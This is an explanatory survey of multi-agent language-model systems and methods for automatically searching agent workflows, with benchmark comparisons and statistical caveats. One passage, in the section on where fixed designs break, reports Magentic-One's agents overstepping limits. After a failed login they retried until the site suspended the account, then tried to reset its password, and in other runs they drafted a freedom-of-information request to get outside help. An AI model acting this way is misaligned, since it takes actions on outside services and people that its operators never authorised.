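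AgentOrchestra's fourth specialist writes new tools when the existing ones don't fit. It made over 50, and the team reused about 30% of them. AgentOrchestra scored 83.39% with this agent and 79.07% without it on GAIA's test set, whose answers are hidden. With about 300 questions, a difference must be roughly six points to be statistically significant, so the 4.32-point gain is weak evidence that the agent helps.

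| System | Date | Base models | GAIA questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (historical) | November 2024 | GPT-4o | Test | 32.33% |
| Magentic-One (historical) | November 2024 | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Test | 38.00% |
| AgentOrchestra | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | Test | 83.39% |
| AgentOrchestra | 2025 | The same | Validation | 82.42% |
| OWL, re-run by Ren and colleagues | January 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Validation | 64.24% |
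| OWL, re-run by Ren and colleagues | January 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast, with GPT-4.1 Mini for the workers | Validation | 55.15% |

This table can't be used to rank designs, because the scores also depend on the base models. The test score more than doubled from Magentic-One to AgentOrchestra, but every base model changed too. OWL's score fell nine points when Ren and colleagues gave its workers a weaker model without changing the design.

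Some evidence suggests that AgentOrchestra's design helps. Its planner runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 64% on the same public questions in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 18 points below AgentOrchestra. But AgentOrchestra could also use o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had different tools. Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing a single agent with the same models and tools, which would help separate the effect of the team design from those differences.

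On Humanity's Last Exam, where tools add less, AgentOrchestra scored 25.9%, and o3 scored 20.3% without any tools.

### Where fixed designs break

Ren and colleagues compare a hand-written workflow to a decision tree because engineers list the states a task can be in and specify what happens in each. Problems arise when a task reaches a state they didn't list. In one GAIA question, OWL's web agent had to find every winner of the American television show *Survivor*, with their birth dates. It found all the winners but not all the birth dates. OWL had rules for success and failure but none for partial success, and the agent marked the subtask as successful. Later steps used the incomplete list and reached a wrong answer.

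Similarly, the web agent included two albums from 1999 when asked for albums released before 1999. The coding agent used page counts when asked for a reading speed in words per day, because it had no word counts. OWL continued with the task both times. An engineer could add a rule for each case, but the system would probably fail in some other way on the next question.

Ren and colleagues, most of whom work at Coral Protocol, built an alternative in which an orchestrator reads each result and decides in plain language what to do next. It caught all three errors. With the weaker workers, it scored 63.64% against OWL's 55.15%. That gap could be chance, since a difference on 165 questions would have to be nearly eleven points to be statistically significant. With Grok 4.1 Fast in every role, the two systems tied at 64.24%, and OWL did better on the easiest questions. Perhaps rigid rules do less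 harm with strong workers because they leave fewer half-finished results.

Magentic-One's more flexible orchestrator also ran into unforeseen situations. During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In a few other runs, the agents sought help from people, once by drafting a freedom of information request to a government body.

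A fixed team may also have the wrong members. Fourney and colleagues acknowledge that unneeded agents can distract the orchestrator and that the team may lack expertise a task requires. For example, Magentic-One turns audio into a transcript, so none of its agents can answer a question about a piece of music. A developer can easily add an audio agent but has to anticipate that a task will need one.

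MetaGPT's roles suit new software projects better than other work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes an early release in which each role works from the previous role's output instead of from the shared task environment. Files therefore end up where the architect's initial design puts them, even if the task expects them somewhere else. In the fixed sequence, the product manager also writes a competitive analysis, which is hard to justify when the user wants one small function.

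Fourney and colleagues argue that dividing a team by tools rather than by role avoids some of this. A researcher and a data analyst may both need a browser, whereas one good browsing agent can serve any task. The argument is reasonable, but they had not tested it and called for a direct comparison.

Moving a team to a new domain also takes work. The same Magentic-One team ran on three benchmarks, which is a point in favour of general-purpose designs, but it needed some preparation for each. On WebArena, which tests agents on imitation websites, the agents reported that an imitation of Reddit was the wrong site, so the developers added an explanation to the prompt. They wrote similar notes for three other sites. Magentic-One then solved 35.1% of the tasks the developers had used for debugging and 30.5% of those they had set aside. Fourney and colleagues took this as a sign of mild overfitting,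 although a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCO-OP* that people still largely design multi-agent systems, such as CAMEL, MetaGPT, AutoGen and debate, by hand or from templates, which limits how well the systems carry over to new tasks. Much of this work is repetitive. A designer changes a prompt or a role, runs some sample tasks, and keeps the change if the score improves. A program can do this many more times than a person can, as long as it has sample tasks and a reliable way to score them. In genomics, one of the fields *AGENTCO-OP* targets, the same list of genes can have several plausible interpretations, and there may be no single right answer to score against.

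## Searching for a workflow automatically

Before a program can take over a designer's trial and error, researchers have to specify what the program may change, how it scores a workflow and how it chooses what to try next. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptFlow*, write the goal as

W* = argmax over W in S of E[J(W, T)]

Here W is a workflow and T is a random task of the kind the system will face. The search space S contains every workflow the method can represent. The scoring function J(W, T) measures how well W does on T, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E[J(W, T)] is W's average score over tasks, and W* is the workflow in S with the highest average.

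A program can't average over future tasks, so it runs W on n validation questions with known answers and uses the mean score, (J(W, T₁) + … + J(W, Tₙ)) / n. It also can't try every workflow in S, so a search algorithm chooses which ones to try. The algorithm can't use the calculus that trains neural networks, which works out how a tiny change to each number would affect the result, because a workflow consists of words and code. To find out whether a change helps, it has to run the new workflow on the questions, and these runs account for most of the cost of the search.

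The choice of S limits what any algorithm can find. If S contains only different prompts for a chain of three calls, no algorithm can discover that the chain needs a fourth call.

### ADAS: a model that programs agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), took computer code as the search space. A general-purpose programming language can express any procedure, so in principle S contains every possible workflow. Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, has one model, the "meta agent", write agents that a cheaper model then runs. The researchers supplied fewer than 100 lines of code for basics such as calling a model and formatting a prompt. The meta agent only has to write one function, which takes in a task and returns an answer. The search works like this:

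1. The archive starts with known designs, such as chain-of-thought, self-consistency and debate.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and writes the code for it. It then reviews its own design twice to make sure the idea is new.
3. A program runs the code on the validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent can revise it up to five times.
4. The new agent goes into the archive with its score, and the search returns to step 2.

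The archive also keeps weak designs, which turned out to be useful. In the run on ARC, a set of puzzles where the solver infers a rule from pairs of grids, the third design wrote several solutions, refined them, then combined the best. Many later designs copied this pattern. Varied feedback appeared in round 5, expert critics that each judge one trait in round 11, and imitation human reviewers in round 12. None of these three ideas scored well at first, but the best agent of the run combined them.

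In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. Each search lasted 30 rounds, or 25 for ARC. The table compares the results with the best of seven hand-designed agents and with a method that optimizes only the prompt. DROP is a reading test that gives partial credit, and MGSM contains maths problems in several languages.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Optimized prompt | Meta Agent Search |
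|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large. On MMLU and GPQA, the lead over the optimized prompt is about two points, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, and no arrangement of calls can supply it. Some of what the search found carried over to other tests. The best MGSM agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

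The ARC result is weaker. The best agent scored 13.7% and self-consistency scored 8.0%, but their margins of error overlap. Hu and colleagues also picked their top three ARC agents by accuracy on the 60 test questions, so 13.7% is probably a little high.

Even this small search took a lot of computation. In each of the 25 rounds, the agent ran five times on each of 20 validation questions. That comes to 2,500 agent runs, and one run can involve many model calls.

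### AFlow: a tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also searches over code but argues that ADAS does so inefficiently. ADAS keeps its past attempts in one list, which makes it hard for the model to identify which change caused which result. AFlow keeps them in a tree, where each workflow is its parent plus one change.

AFlow also searches a smaller space. The base model, the randomness of its output and the output format stay fixed, and only the prompts and the code connecting the calls can change. To speed up the search, the researchers supplied ready-made parts called operators:

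- Generate writes an answer, and Format puts it into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer and rewrites it.
- Ensemble chooses among several answers.
- Test runs code against test cases and repairs it after a failure.
- Programmer writes a Python program and runs it, with up to three tries.
- Custom is an ordinary model call, with a prompt that the search writes.

AFlow did not need the full set of operators to do well on GSM8K. With only the Custom operator, it scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with the full set, and it produced ensemble-like structures on its own.

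AFlow searches with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The method grows a tree of possible moves and spends more trials on branches that have done well. Before the search starts, AFlow sets aside 20% of the questions for validation and runs a blank template on them five times. It keeps the questions whose scores vary most between runs. This saves money, but it can discard questions that the template always fails, even if a better workflow might solve them.

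Each round then has four steps. AFlow selects an existing workflow, and a model called the optimizer makes one change to it. AFlow tests the result five times on the validation questions, then records the mean score and whether the change helped. The candidates for selection are the three best workflows so far and the blank template. Candidate i has probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

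where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of candidate i and s_max is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal share of λ = 0.2. The second divides the rest by score, and α = 0.4 controls how strongly it favours the leader.

Suppose AFlow is working on school maths problems and has already made three changes to the blank template, W0. The scores below are made up, in percentage points. (On a scale from 0 to 1, the same α would make the four chances almost equal.)

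| Workflow | How it works | Score | Chance in round 4 | Chance in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | Blank template | 60 | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| W1 | W0 plus Ensemble over three answers | 70 | 68.4% | 22.6% |
| W2 | W0 plus Programmer | 66 | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| W3 | W0 with a longer prompt | 62 | 7.6% | – |
| W4 | W2 plus Ensemble | 73 | – | 63.5% |

In round 4, AFlow happens to draw W2. The optimizer reads W2's code and a log of its answers next to the correct ones. Many of the errors come from programs that misread the problem, so the optimizer adds two written solutions and an Ensemble step to choose among the three answers. Five validation runs give 72, 74, 73, 75 and 71, a mean of 73. AFlow stores the new workflow as W4 and notes on W2 that this change gained seven points.

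W4 now replaces W3 in the top three, and the probabilities change. In round 5, AFlow draws W4. The optimizer adds a reviewer that can rewrite the final answer without working through the problem again, and the mean falls eight points to 65. AFlow records this failure on W4, so the optimizer will have that information if AFlow selects W4 again. The top three haven't improved, so the count of rounds without improvement rises from zero to one. The search ends when this count reaches five, or after 20 rounds in total.

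In the real GSM8K search, accuracy also fell in round 5, when a review step changed answers without further reasoning. It fell again in round 14, when a step that rephrased each problem overemphasized discounts.

### What the original AFlow results were worth

In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the optimizer and GPT-4o-mini ran the workflows. The self-consistency baseline generated five answers and chose one by vote. All the MATH questions came from the hardest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

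| Test | Single call | Self-consistency | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

The 5.7% improvement the paper reports is relative. AFlow's average lead over self-consistency is 4.3 percentage points, and it varies a lot by test. On HumanEval, the lead is 3.1 points, or about four of the roughly 131 test problems. The biggest gains are on MBPP and MATH, where AFlow's workflows could run code. On MBPP, the Test operator could also check solutions against the first of each problem's test cases. Self-consistency votes among written answers without such a check, so part of AFlow's gain comes from running code rather than from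 how the calls are arranged.

The workflows look familiar. The best one for MBPP writes three solutions, picks one, tests it and tries to repair it if the test fails. A competent engineer might have written the same workflow, which is reassuring about the search but leaves its contribution less clear. ADAS and AFlow both produce workflows that make several model calls per question, and in later tests at equal cost, both scored below self-consistency.

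ADAS's poor scores in this table are somewhat suspect. It scored 53.4 on MBPP here, far below a single call, but 77.1 in a 2026 comparison that also used GPT-4o-mini, where it beat a single call. A search method's score depends heavily on who runs it, which optimizer they use and how carefully they run it.

The cost of searching for a workflow is separate from the cost of running it. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search with the recommended settings of 20 rounds and five validation runs per round. That adds about 44 cents per question if the workflow answers 100 questions, but only about 0.04 cents if it answers 100,000.

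### GPTSwarm and EvoAgent

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches a much narrower space. A person chooses the agents, and the search learns which links between them to keep. With d possible links there are 2^d possible graphs, more than a million for 20 links. GPTSwarm learns a probability θ of including each link instead of trying every graph. Each θ starts at 0.5 (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

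In each round, GPTSwarm draws M graphs at random according to these probabilities, runs each one on a question and gives it a score u, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then updates the probabilities by a standard rule called REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + (η/M) · Σ u(Gᵢ) · ∇ log p(Gᵢ)

Here p(Gᵢ) is the probability of drawing graph Gᵢ, and η is the step size. For a link whose probability is 0.5, a graph that produces a correct answer adds 2 to the sum if it includes the link and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. A graph that produces a wrong answer adds nothing. Over many rounds, links that tend to appear in successful graphs become more likely to be included.

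In one experiment, half the agents were ordinary and half were instructed to give wrong answers to MMLU questions. After 200 rounds of four graphs each, using GPT-4 Turbo, the accuracy of the swarm's majority vote had only recovered to that of one ordinary agent. Zhuge and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary agents all having the same prompt. Seven agents with different roles beat the single agent by 2.1 ± 1.1 points, a small gain for seven agents. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) likewise found that GPTSwarm's pruning did more to save computation than to raise scores. In that paper's own method, better prompts contributed more.

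*EvoAgent* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to turn one existing agent into a team through mutation, crossover and selection. In a hypothetical example, a trip-planning agent might mutate into one agent that tracks the budget and another that specializes in train timetables. Crossover could combine the two, and selection would keep the more useful of the resulting agents. The project page presents this as a way to extend any agent framework into a multi-agent system without further human design.

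*EvoMAS* (2026) is a newer evolutionary method that can change more parts of the system, including the prompts, base models, tools and topology. Each mutation changes only one kind of component, so it is easier to tell what caused a change in score. Crossover takes the whole topology from one parent and mixes the agents' settings from both, because joining halves of two communication patterns might produce one that doesn't work at all.

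| Method | What the search can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The whole program, including prompts, tools, loops and branches | In principle nothing, though the tests used one fixed base model |
| AFlow | Prompts, and code with loops and branches | The base model, its randomness and the output format |
| GPTSwarm | Links between chosen agents, and separately their prompts | Loops, conditional branches and new agents |
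| EvoAgent | The settings of the agents, and so the make-up of the team | New control logic, such as a loop that runs until a test passes |

GPTSwarm's graphs must be acyclic, meaning that no path of links leads back to its starting point. They therefore can't represent a workflow that tests a program, repairs it and tests it again, unless the loop runs inside a single agent. But GPTSwarm only has to learn a few dozen numbers, while ADAS has to find a good program among endlessly many bad ones.

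### JudgeFlow: finding the part to blame

The score alone doesn't show which step of a workflow caused a wrong answer. AFlow's optimizer can read the logs, but nothing directs it to the faulty part. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a model used only to judge which part caused the error.

JudgeFlow builds each workflow from blocks, each of which is a sequence, a loop or a conditional branch. For every failed question, a judge model receives the question, the correct answer and each block's output. It ranks the blocks by their responsibility for the failure, with 1 as the most responsible. JudgeFlow adds up each block's ranks over all failures and picks the block with the lowest total. If three blocks receive ranks of 1, 2, 3 on one failure, 2, 1, 3 on another and 1, 3, 2 on a third, their totals are 4, 6 and 8, so JudgeFlow picks the first block. Any one ranking may be wrong,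 but random errors tend to cancel out over many failures. The optimizer receives examples of the chosen block's failures and may modify the block, remove it or attach a new block to it.

In one GSM8K search, the workflow's first block wrote three solutions and combined them, and the second turned the result into a program. The judge sometimes attributed errors to the second block, but overall it attributed more to the first. The optimizer therefore inserted a block between them to refine the solutions before the second block used them.

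With GPT-4o-mini in every role, JudgeFlow averaged 82.2% on GSM8K, MATH, MBPP and HumanEval. In the same comparison, AFlow scored 78.7%, GPTSwarm 75.9%, self-consistency 75.6% and ADAS 73.2%. On MBPP, JudgeFlow improved rapidly within its first five rounds, while AFlow barely improved until late in the search. One round on GSM8K cost $0.45 to run the workflow on the questions and only $0.01 for the judge, or about $9 for a full search of 20 rounds.

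Ma and colleagues found that JudgeFlow outperformed AFlow, but the improvement could come from either the judge or the blocks, since AFlow has neither. A test that kept the same blocks but chose which one to blame at random would show whether the judge helps.

### AgentFactory: searching over models too

ADAS and AFlow do not change the base model. If that model lacks medical knowledge, better prompts and more calls can help only to a limited extent. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over pairs (m, w), where m is a model and w a workflow. The model may be an existing one or one that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a chosen set of examples. The optimizer picks the starting model, the training data and the settings, then writes the workflow as code. It stops when it meets all its targets for accuracy, cost and speed, or after 20 rounds.

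One search on FinEval, a Chinese test of financial knowledge, started with a single model call, which scored 62.3%. By round 4, the optimizer had found a workflow in which several experts check each other, which scored 66.7%. Fine-tuning on financial data in round 5 raised the score to 72.5%. In round 11, the optimizer added maths problems to the training data because many questions involved calculation, and the score rose to 74.6%. After a further change took the score past the 75% target, the optimizer simplified the workflow, which cut the running cost from $1.14 to $0.60, and stopped at round 17.

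| Starting models | AFlow average | AgentFactory average | AFlow running cost | AgentFactory running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 68.9% | $0.29 | $0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5% | 83.9% | $2.13 | $0.68 |

These averages cover eight benchmarks. In the GPT-4o-mini row, AgentFactory cost less partly because it could also use the much cheaper Llama model, which AFlow could not. The running costs exclude fine-tuning, which could take up to four hours per session on four GPUs.

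AgentFactory's training data also included the training portions of the benchmarks. This is legitimate, but AFlow's models had no such practice, so the 9.1-point lead with Llama isn't evidence of a better search algorithm. Trials of the separate parts are more informative. With Llama, the full system beat workflow search alone by 8.2% and fine-tuning alone by 12.7%, so each seems to add something to the other. The choice of optimizer also matters, since the Llama average dropped from 68.7% to 58.0% when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o in that role.

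### What limits automatic search

AFlow makes up to 100 passes over the validation questions (20 rounds of five runs each). With 200 questions, that is up to 20,000 workflow runs. This is affordable when each run makes a few short calls to a small model, but much less so for a team like Magentic-One, where a single task can cost several dollars. *FlowSteer* (2026) notes that AFlow's search can become expensive as workflows grow more complex. Hu and colleagues tested ADAS only on questions that an agent answers in one step, without a long interaction with an environment, and left harder settings to future work.

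The search also needs questions with known answers. JudgeFlow doesn't remove this requirement, because its judge has to see the correct answer too. There are thousands of suitable questions for maths and short programs, but GAIA has only about 165 public ones. AFlow's 20% split would leave 33 of them for validation, so a single question would move the score by three points. Hu and colleagues call for new scoring functions for tasks without an answer key, but if a model scores the results, the search may only find workflows that the model rates highly, whether or not they work better.

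A small validation set also makes it easy to pick a lucky workflow. Suppose 20 workflows are each right 70% of the time, and each is tested on its own random set of 100 questions. The best of them would score about 78 or 79% on average, though none is better than the others. Testing them all on the same questions removes some of this luck, but not all of it. Running every question five times averages out the model's randomness, but not the luck in which questions were chosen. The usual protection is to report scores on test questions that were not used in the search.

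There is some evidence that automatically found workflows don't overfit badly to the benchmark used in the search. Ma and colleagues ran the workflow AFlow had found for MATH on GSM8K, where it scored 91.95%, compared with 90.1% for the workflow AFlow had found for GSM8K itself. The search may be finding steps that are useful in general, such as writing several solutions and checking them. If so, a developer may not need a new search for every kind of question.

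Fitting a workflow too closely to one model may be the greater risk. When GPT-4o-mini ran two of AFlow's workflows on HumanEval, the one found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% and the one found using GPT-4o-mini itself scored 94.7%. Hu and colleagues saw something similar on ARC, where the best agent for GPT-3.5 had an elaborate feedback mechanism but stronger models did better with a simpler one. Developers now replace their models every few months, so they may soon have to repeat the search.

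ADAS and AFlow produce one workflow for a whole set of questions. AFlow's best workflow for MATH writes and runs a program, refines its result, writes three more solutions and chooses among the four answers. That takes at least six model calls, even for a problem that one call would solve. A workflow can adapt a little through its branches. For example, the MBPP workflow attempts a repair only when a test fails. But Yue and colleagues class such methods as static, because the search fixes all possible paths before the system receives a real task.

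*AdaptFlow* sorts questions into groups with similar wording and adapts a shared workflow to each group. For a group of new questions, a model writes a description without seeing the answers, then adjusts the workflow to fit. MaAS goes further by composing a workflow for each question. It averaged 79.4% in JudgeFlow's comparison, close to AFlow's 78.7%.

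## Assembling a new team for each task

Some systems choose the team after receiving the question, so they can use fewer resources on a simple sum and more on a difficult proof. Yue and colleagues distinguish three levels of freedom: selecting parts of a fixed structure, generating a new workflow before the run, and editing the workflow during the run. Selection is the easiest to control, but it cannot add a checker or a tool that the designers left out.

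### DyLAN: dropping the weakest agents

DyLAN, an early system of this kind, selects from a pool of candidate agents. It first gives them a trial run, in which they answer over several rounds and rate each other's answers. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (2023) defines the contribution of agent i in round t − 1 as

c(i, t−1) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · c(j, t)

Here w(i, j) is the rating that agent j gives agent i's answer, and c(j, t) is agent j's contribution in the next round. The calculation runs backwards from the last round, so a good rating counts for more if it comes from an agent that went on to be useful. DyLAN adds up each agent's contributions over all rounds and keeps the k agents with the highest totals.

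Suppose three agents contribute equally in the last round, one third each. They rate the first agent's earlier answer 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the second's 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the third's 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Weighting each rating by one third gives earlier contributions of 0.43, 0.40 and 0.17. With k = 2, DyLAN keeps the first two agents and drops the third.

In one of the paper's comparisons, DyLAN scored 70.5% with an average of 4.39 model calls per question, while debate scored 69.3% with 12. The reduction in calls is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The agents produce the ratings themselves, so agents that share a mistake may rate each other highly for it.

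### MaAS: sampling a workflow and stopping early

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, present MaAS, which learns a probability distribution over workflows. It has four layers, each with the same set of operators, such as a direct answer, chain-of-thought, ReAct or a debate. A small neural network called the controller reads the question and picks the operators for each layer. The training objective is accuracy minus weighted cost:

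maximize E[U(G; q, a) − λ · C(G; q)]

Here q is a question, a is its correct answer and G is a workflow that the controller samples for q. U measures how well the workflow does, C is the number of tokens it uses, and λ sets the weight given to C. The researchers used values of λ from 0.001 to 0.01.

In each layer, the controller scores every operator, taking into account the question and the operators it picked in earlier layers. It then takes operators in order, starting with the highest score, until their combined score passes a threshold of 0.3. If S₍₁₎ is the highest score, S₍₂₎ the next highest and so on, the number of operators it takes is

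t = the smallest k for which S₍₁₎ + … + S₍ₖ₎ > 0.3

The controller therefore runs only one operator when it rates that operator far above the others, and several when none stands out. One operator, "exit", ends the workflow.

The table shows how MaAS processes two questions, with made-up scores in brackets. The easy question is to find 15% of 80. The hard one is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if no two of a certain three may be neighbours.

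| Layer | Easy question | Calls | Hard question | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct answer (0.45) | 1 | Chain-of-thought (0.21) and debate (0.18) | 10 |
| 2 | Exit (0.40) | 0 | Ensemble (0.34) | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | Criticise and rewrite (0.33) | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | Exit (0.52) | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 13 |

The debate uses nine of the thirteen calls because three agents each give an opening answer and then respond in two more rounds. The controller gave "exit" probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer for two easy questions in the paper.

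During training, MaAS samples four workflows per question and gives each a weight equal to its share of the total accuracy minus λ times its share of the total cost. Suppose the four workflows use 1, 2, 4 and 13 calls of equal length, and λ = 0.01. If all four solve an easy question, each gets 0.25 for accuracy. Subtracting the cost term lowers the 1-call workflow's weight by 0.0005 and the 13-call workflow's by 0.0065, so training slightly favours the 1-call workflow. If only the 13-call workflow solves a hard question, its weight is 0.9935 and the others fall just below zero. At these settings, cost matters mainly when workflows are equally accurate.

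MaAS and AFlow scored about the same on MATH using GPT-4o-mini (51.8% and 51.3%), but MaAS cost less. Training it cost $3.38, compared with $22.50 for AFlow, and running it on the test questions cost $0.42, compared with $1.66. Removing MaAS's exit operator raised the cost per HumanEval problem by 65% and lowered the score by 1.4 points.

On GAIA, MaAS scored 20.7% and AFlow 8.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to GAIA's mixture of web searches, files and images, which no single workflow handles well. Their explanation is plausible, but both scores are low and come from a weak base model, and MaAS did less well when other researchers tested it.

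### MAS-Zero: designing without an answer key

MaAS needs training questions with known answers. Ke, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-ZERO*, try to do without them by having a model design, test and revise a team while it works on the question. The process has three steps:

1. **Try simple methods.** The system runs chain-of-thought, self-consistency, debate and self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. This gives four candidate answers.
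2. **Design and revise.** A designer model splits the question into subtasks and adapts one of those methods to each. A program runs the design. The designer then reads every agent's output and checks whether each subtask was solvable and whether the subtasks together covered the whole question. It revises the design accordingly. Five rounds give five more answers.
3. **Choose an answer.** The designer ranks the nine candidates by how often each answer occurs, removes invalid ones and picks one of the rest.

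An agent can report that its subtask is too hard, which tells the designer to split it further or assign a different method.

With GPT-4o in every role, MAS-Zero scored 33.3% on 24 problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, compared with 20.8% for AFlow and 16.7% for self-consistency. Its lead over AFlow was only three problems. On BrowseComp, a search test, it scored 9.5%, compared with 8.7% for self-consistency. On Frames, another search test, it scored 65.2%, below debate's 70.5%. Ke and colleagues suspect that wrong answers backed by retrieved web pages are harder for the designer to spot.

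The last step, choosing among the candidate answers, mattered most. MAS-Zero averaged 42.0% over AIME and GPQA, but only 20.3% when it submitted the answer from its fifth design instead, so the last revision was often not the best one. Choosing among only the four simple methods gave 34.4%, slightly above AFlow's 33.9%.

Choosing the correct answer whenever it appeared among the nine attempts would have brought the GPQA score close to 95%. That figure overstates what better checking could achieve, because GPQA questions have four options and nine attempts will often include the right one by luck.

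Stronger base models left less room for improvement. With o3-mini in every role, MAS-Zero solved 90.0% of the AIME problems and debate solved 86.7%, a difference of one problem in thirty. Weaker models, including GPT-4.1-nano and gpt-oss-20b, could not serve as the designer because they did not follow instructions reliably and often wrote code that would not run.

### AOrchestra: creating one subagent at a time

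MAS-Zero designs a whole team and then runs it. AOrchestra, which Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AORCHESTRA*, creates a single subagent, reads its result and only then decides what to do next. The orchestrator has two possible actions. Finish(y) submits y as the final answer, and Delegate(Φ) creates a subagent from four parts, Φ = (I, C, T, M):

- I is the instruction, which sets the subtask and says what counts as success.
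- C is the context, meaning the earlier findings that this subagent needs.
- T is the set of tools. For GAIA, the orchestrator can choose from web search, page reading, code execution, image analysis and audio analysis.
- M is the base model, which the orchestrator picks from a list with prices.

The orchestrator cannot search or run code itself. A subagent works on its subtask for up to 50 steps and returns a summary, any useful files or references, and any error messages. A reviewing model also checks the record of the subagent's work and lists what it completed and what remains. The orchestrator receives all this and the number of attempts remaining out of ten, then either delegates again or finishes.

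One GAIA question is about a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal. The answer is the number of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" that have a visible hand. On the first attempt, the orchestrator instructed a subagent to identify the exhibition, find the set of figures and count the hands, and included a guess at the figures' catalogue numbers. The context contained the exhibition's likely title, "Celebrating the Year of the Ram", and a note that the museum owns a famous set of twelve zodiac figures.

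The subagent reported that the guessed numbers belonged to unrelated works, so the orchestrator ruled them out in its second instruction and suggested another set. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator had 11 as its tentative answer. It had subagents check other animals, such as the monkey and the dog, and submitted 11 on the tenth attempt. Answering the question cost $3.06.

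The context can also carry instructions for rebuilding lost work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, every subagent starts in a fresh container, an isolated environment that keeps nothing from earlier attempts. If the orchestrator delegates again, it has to list the steps that worked so the next subagent can repeat them.

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with ReAct, the coding-agent platform OpenHands, the minimal coding agent mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can start subagents with predefined roles. They tested the systems on all 165 public GAIA questions, 70 Terminal-Bench tasks and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The table gives AOrchestra's score on one attempt per task, followed by that of the best comparison system with the same base model.

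| Subagents' base model | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% (OpenHands, 66.1%) | 52.9% (mini-SWE-agent, 34.3%) | 82.0% (ReAct, 64.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% (OpenHands, 63.6%) | 31.4% (mini-SWE-agent, 30.0%) | 76.0% (mini-SWE-agent, 84.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6% (OpenHands, 54.6%) | 35.7% (Claude Code, 34.3%) | 70.0% (OpenHands, 68.0%) |

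The abstract gives the gain with Gemini 3 Flash as a "16.28% relative improvement" over the strongest baseline, but the conclusion gives the same figure in percentage points. The scores fit percentage points much better, because the three gaps in the top row average 16.8 points, while the average relative improvement would be about 34%.

Only the gains in the top row are large enough to be statistically significant. AOrchestra's orchestrator ran on Gemini 3 Flash in every row, so in the lower two rows it used a model that its competitors did not have. Some of the comparison systems may have been poorly set up. Claude Code scored 25% on SWE-bench with Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, while a plain ReAct loop with the same model scored 63%.

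AOrchestra led on GAIA but cost $0.79 per question with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with $0.07 for ReAct, which scored 49.1%. Simply retrying ReAct would probably not close the gap in scores, since at least one of three attempts was right on only 66.1% of the questions. With DeepSeek subagents, AOrchestra still scored 67.9% and cost $0.14 per question.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether selecting the context helps by running AOrchestra on 50 GAIA questions in three ways. It scored 96% when the orchestrator chose what to pass to subagents, 86% when subagents received only an instruction, and 84% when they inherited the orchestrator's whole history. With so few questions, gaps this large are near the limit of what chance could produce.

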